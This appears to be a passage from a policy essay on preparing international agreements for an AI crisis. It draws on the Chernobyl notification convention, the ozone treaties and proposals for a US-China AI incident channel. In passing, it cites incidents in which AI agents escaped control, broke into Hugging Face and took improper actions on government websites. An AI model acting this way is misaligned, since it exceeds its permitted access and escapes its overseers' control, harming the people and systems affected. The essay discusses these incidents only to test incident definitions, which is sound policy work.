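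### What the Soviet Union wanted

Any treaty needed Soviet consent, but the Soviet government told the IAEA nothing for about two days, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept silent in public until 14 May. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings* (1986) that he then proposed an international early-warning system. An American cable in the Reagan Library (1986) lists his other proposals, including a special conference in Vienna and a larger role for the IAEA. A Soviet message that the IAEA circulated to its members suggested a special fund to help countries after an accident.

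The Soviet and US governments were insulting each other in the same month that they were agreeing on a treaty. In the same speech, Gorbachev called Western reporting "a mountain of lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. The White House statement in response, also in the Reagan Library (1986), backed prompt reporting of accidents and complained of "unfounded charges" against the United States. A week later the IAEA's board, on which both governments sat, ordered the drafts.

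Moscow had been accused of secrecy, and offering to be bound by a reporting rule was an easy way to answer. Fischer also describes a dramatic change in the attitude of Soviet officials. At a meeting in Vienna in late August, their experts were frank about most of the reactor's defects, though they still tended to blame the operators. Gorbachev had been in office for just over a year and was already changing Soviet policy, and a Soviet leader in 1979 might have denied everything for longer, so it is hard to say how much of this openness the accident caused.

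The reporting guidelines had existed for about a year when the reactor exploded, and the IAEA had published them in Russian, but the Soviet Union ignored them. Sources disagree about whether Soviet officials had helped to write them. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that they had, while an IAEA official told GAO that they took no active part. The guidelines did not produce a warning, but they were very useful as the draft of a treaty. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund as the agency's director general, was asked what difference the treaty would have made in April and replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

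The obligation is weaker than it sounds because it covers only a release that crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the convention doesn't define significance. France and Italy worried that the country with the accident would decide whether a release was significant. The US State Department answered that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data and might discourage prompt reports. Both points are fair. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay in April on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident or to see that fallout would cross the border. A government that made the same mistake under the treaty could say it hadn't known it had to report the accident.

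Something like this happened in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any release. The levels were too low to harm anyone in Europe, so it isn't clear that the convention required a report. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, and Russia is one of them.

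### The ozone treaties

In 1974 two chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted limits for about a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of CFCs. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined.

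Much of the work to protect the ozone layer came before British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. Two months earlier, after negotiations run by the UN's environment programme, governments had signed a framework treaty in Vienna that set no limits but committed them to keep working on the problem. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was working on substitutes and came to support international limits. Negotiators began with modest cuts that later meetings could tighten, and countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

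The Montreal Protocol suggests that a warning can lead to an agreement before its cause is settled. Scientists obtained the decisive evidence that CFCs were responsible for the ozone hole only in the weeks around the signing, too late for the negotiators to rely on it. But CFCs were a commercial product with a replacement on the way, and neither superpower thought that giving them up would make it lose a war. AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. The nearest would be a leading laboratory that expected safety rules to favour its own systems.

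Wilkinson and colleagues prefer a later example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It extended the Montreal Protocol to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft was ready years before enough governments wanted it. Negotiators also held informal discussions alongside the official ones so that countries could try out a position without committing to it.

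The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can wait for years and still be used, but not that a crisis helps, because there wasn't one. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate on reducing HFCs, and other governments followed over the next three years. If anything, this counts against the claim that only a disaster can break a deadlock between the United States and China, although replacing a refrigerant is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down AI.

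### How fast support fades

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a crisis raises support for an agreement by 12 points, and that half of whatever gain is left disappears every four months. After $t$ months the remaining gain is

$$G(t) = 12 \times 2^{-t/4}$$

| Interval | Months | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to its two conventions | 5 | 5.0 points |
| Cuban missile crisis to the test ban | 10 | 2.1 points |
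| Report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol | 28 | 0.1 points |

In this model, a crisis that doubled the initial gain to 24 points would extend the period by only four months, because the extra support halves at the same rate as the rest. To leave 5 points after 28 months, a crisis would have to raise support by 640 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A draft that cut the negotiations from 28 months to five would leave 5 points from the ordinary gain of 12. If support does fade like this, the time a treaty takes to write should matter much more to its supporters than how frightening the next incident is.

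The model is too simple. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol when, under the model, the gain in support had already vanished, so they evidently didn't need a fresh surge. Before the test ban, too, leaders acted first and sought public backing afterwards. The model also ignores the initial level of support. If 70% of people favoured a proposal before a crisis, it loses nothing important when support falls back to that level.

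Repeated incidents matter most for AI. If a similar shock arrived every six months and each added 12 points, the gain would settle into a cycle between about 6.6 points just before a new incident and 18.6 just after it. The three nuclear accidents came years apart, but AI companies disclosed several incidents in the second half of 2026 alone. The formula assumes that people don't get used to incidents, but they could, and then each one would add less than the last.

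### Ready-made agreements for AI

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write AI agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis. States would settle the scope, main obligations and wording in advance. The rest would be modular, so governments could pick the parts that suited the crisis, whether it involved a biological weapon or a banking failure. They would also agree on "red lines", types of AI risk that nobody should accept. Crossing one would start a set procedure, such as reporting the threat.

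Bank regulation already uses triggers like this. Since the 2008 crisis, a bank whose score for size and importance passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, so nobody has to negotiate these measures during a panic. The method works because regulators can calculate the score from accounts that banks must file. No comparable measure exists for how close an AI system is to escaping its developer's control, so two rivals could end up arguing during a crisis about whether a trigger had been met.

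The plan makes an agreement easier to draft by letting states put off hard questions about enforcement and who bears the costs, but those questions are a large part of what has blocked an agreement. In 1986, governments similarly adopted the text on warnings within months after Chernobyl and left reactor standards and liability for later. If states had AI modules drafted in advance, they would probably adopt only the easy ones. Some of the other recommendations, such as rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, wouldn't include China.

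In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies publish policies on preventing disasters but say little about how they would work with others after one. Mengesha proposes a registry in which laboratories, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for specified scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Drills would show where plans clashed. The argument draws partly on climate cooperation experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common fund when they didn't know how much would avert disaster, even though they wanted it averted. Mengesha aims the proposal mainly at companies and domestic agencies. It would be harder to carry out between rival states, since each government would suspect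 the other of filing a plan it didn't mean to follow.

Governments could also prepare by doing research together. AI governance researchers have examined which safety topics rivals could share without speeding up dangerous capabilities, exposing secrets or giving the other side an opening to do harm. They judged that the most suitable topics were shared protocols and verification, meaning ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement. Verification would be the more valuable of the two, because the test ban became acceptable once negotiators confined it to nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside. Tests of AI models' dangerous abilities are riskier to share, because a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen has to contain some information about how to design one.

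### Designs for an incident channel

The channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 has no published definition of an incident. Several designs would supply one.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, proposed a US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue as officials prepared for a round of talks. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, describes a design in which the two governments would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review each incident together afterwards. The design copies the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998.

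*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS proposal by Elmgren and Koh, suggests who would answer the line in each country. In the United States it would be the State Department, supported by the government's centre for testing AI models. In China it would be the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Officials would use the line regularly for ordinary exchanges to keep it in working order. Reports would be voluntary and purely technical, and neither side would use the line to argue about blame.

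*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends that each government send a confidential report within 48 hours of a serious incident, covering what failed, whether the problem was contained and what the effects were. Reports would again be voluntary, and neither side would punish the other for what its reports revealed.

The two proposals that define an incident would classify real events differently. Elmgren and Koh count only sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent large-scale response. The 48-hour proposal covers death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious disruption of essential infrastructure for more than an hour.

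| Event | Elmgren and Koh's definition | The 48-hour proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long blackout (the invented example) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Only if losses passed $200,000 |
| Claude's improper actions on government websites | No | Probably not |

Neither definition clearly covers the event that OpenAI called a warning shot. A channel meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack should cover an escaped AI agent that has done little damage so far, because that is when a warning is most useful. A $200,000 threshold would also let in trivial incidents. Ordinary software errors often cost a company that much, and officials who received hundreds of such reports would soon stop reading them.

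The 48-hour deadline is too generous. The Soviet government took about two days to tell the IAEA about Chernobyl, and Western Europe was furious. The rule would have allowed roughly that delay. Forty-eight hours might suit the written report, with a short first message due within an hour or two of discovery.

### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing have had hotlines for decades, but the hotlines have often failed in crises. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999 and the Hainan collision of 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh. The separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which makes it nearly useless in an emergency. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again during the balloon dispute of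 early 2023.

After Pelosi's visit, China also cancelled several sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings that Godek and Elmgren use as their model. Those meetings didn't resume until 2024. Godek and Elmgren say precedent shows that the two countries can keep up a dialogue when its scope is narrow, meetings are regular and both sides find it useful. The return of the maritime meetings partly supports this. But they stopped for more than a year during the worst quarrel of the period, and an AI incident could easily happen at such a time.

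In all four cases, Beijing was angry with Washington or embarrassed, and refusing to talk was a way to show it, so better equipment wouldn't have helped. To address this, Elmgren and Koh would have civilians run the channel and would exclude incidents that are clearly one state's attack on the other. Both measures are sensible, but in the first hours after a blackout nobody may know whether it was an attack, and a government that suspects one may decide not to answer.

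A crisis channel would be safer if it didn't depend on anyone deciding to answer. Automatic messages and receipts would give governments less chance to make a political point by staying silent. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have sent each other routine written notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Elmgren and Koh suggest as a partial model. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. The Chernobyl convention similarly requires each party to keep a contact point available at all times.

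Personal contacts can work when official ones are slow. About four days after Chernobyl, Soviet employees of the IAEA privately asked American colleagues where they could buy a plastic film to hold down radioactive dust. The Americans named a company, and GAO was told that the Soviets bought the film. This unplanned exchange happened because Soviet and American specialists already worked for the same agency. That is a good argument for regular meetings between AI testers from rival states, even if the meetings produce no documents.

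### How to tell whether preparation works

The nuclear record allows a rough comparison of preparation with and without a crisis. From 1981 to 1984 a powerful government backed an idea for a convention, but there was no fresh disaster and the effort failed. In 1979 there was an accident and a director general who wanted conventions, but the accident did no harm abroad, there were no agreed guidelines, and governments wouldn't negotiate. In 1986 guidelines existed when a disaster crossed borders, and treaties followed in five months. We would expect this pattern if treaties required both a crisis and preparation. Kigali doesn't fit, since governments used that draft without a crisis. WannaCry and COVID-19 fit better, because both crossed borders when governments were poorly prepared, and both led to little.

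Five or six cases are too few to settle the question, and historians judge whether governments were "prepared" already knowing how each case ended. A fairer method would be to list the drafts and institutions in a field before a crisis, then compare the list with what governments agree afterward. For AI, a researcher could start now by recording each proposed US-China agreement, who in each government had seen it, and which questions it left open. A draft that nobody in a government had seen shouldn't count as preparation there. If the two governments signed something close to a listed draft after the next serious incident, and did so sooner than they had reached comparable agreements without a draft, preparation would deserve some of the credit.

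Officials can test an incident channel without waiting for a disaster by placing calls at random times and publishing how many the other side answered and how quickly. If one side answered a call every month for a year, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, because a line that failed that often would get through twelve calls in a row about 5% of the time. Calls during a dispute, such as one over chip exports or Taiwan, would be much more informative than calls in a calm month, and either government could place one to find out whether the line still worked.

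Another test is to ask officials in each country, separately, which of the same twenty invented incidents they would report, and then compare the answers. If Washington would report an escaped AI agent and Beijing wouldn't, each government would misread the other's silence, and it would be better to discover this in an exercise than in a crisis. The answers might also show whether the governments would report incidents that embarrassed their own companies, although officials could claim to be more open in an exercise than they would be in practice. A better test of their openness is whether either side ever uses the reporting channel to disclose something the other didn't already know.
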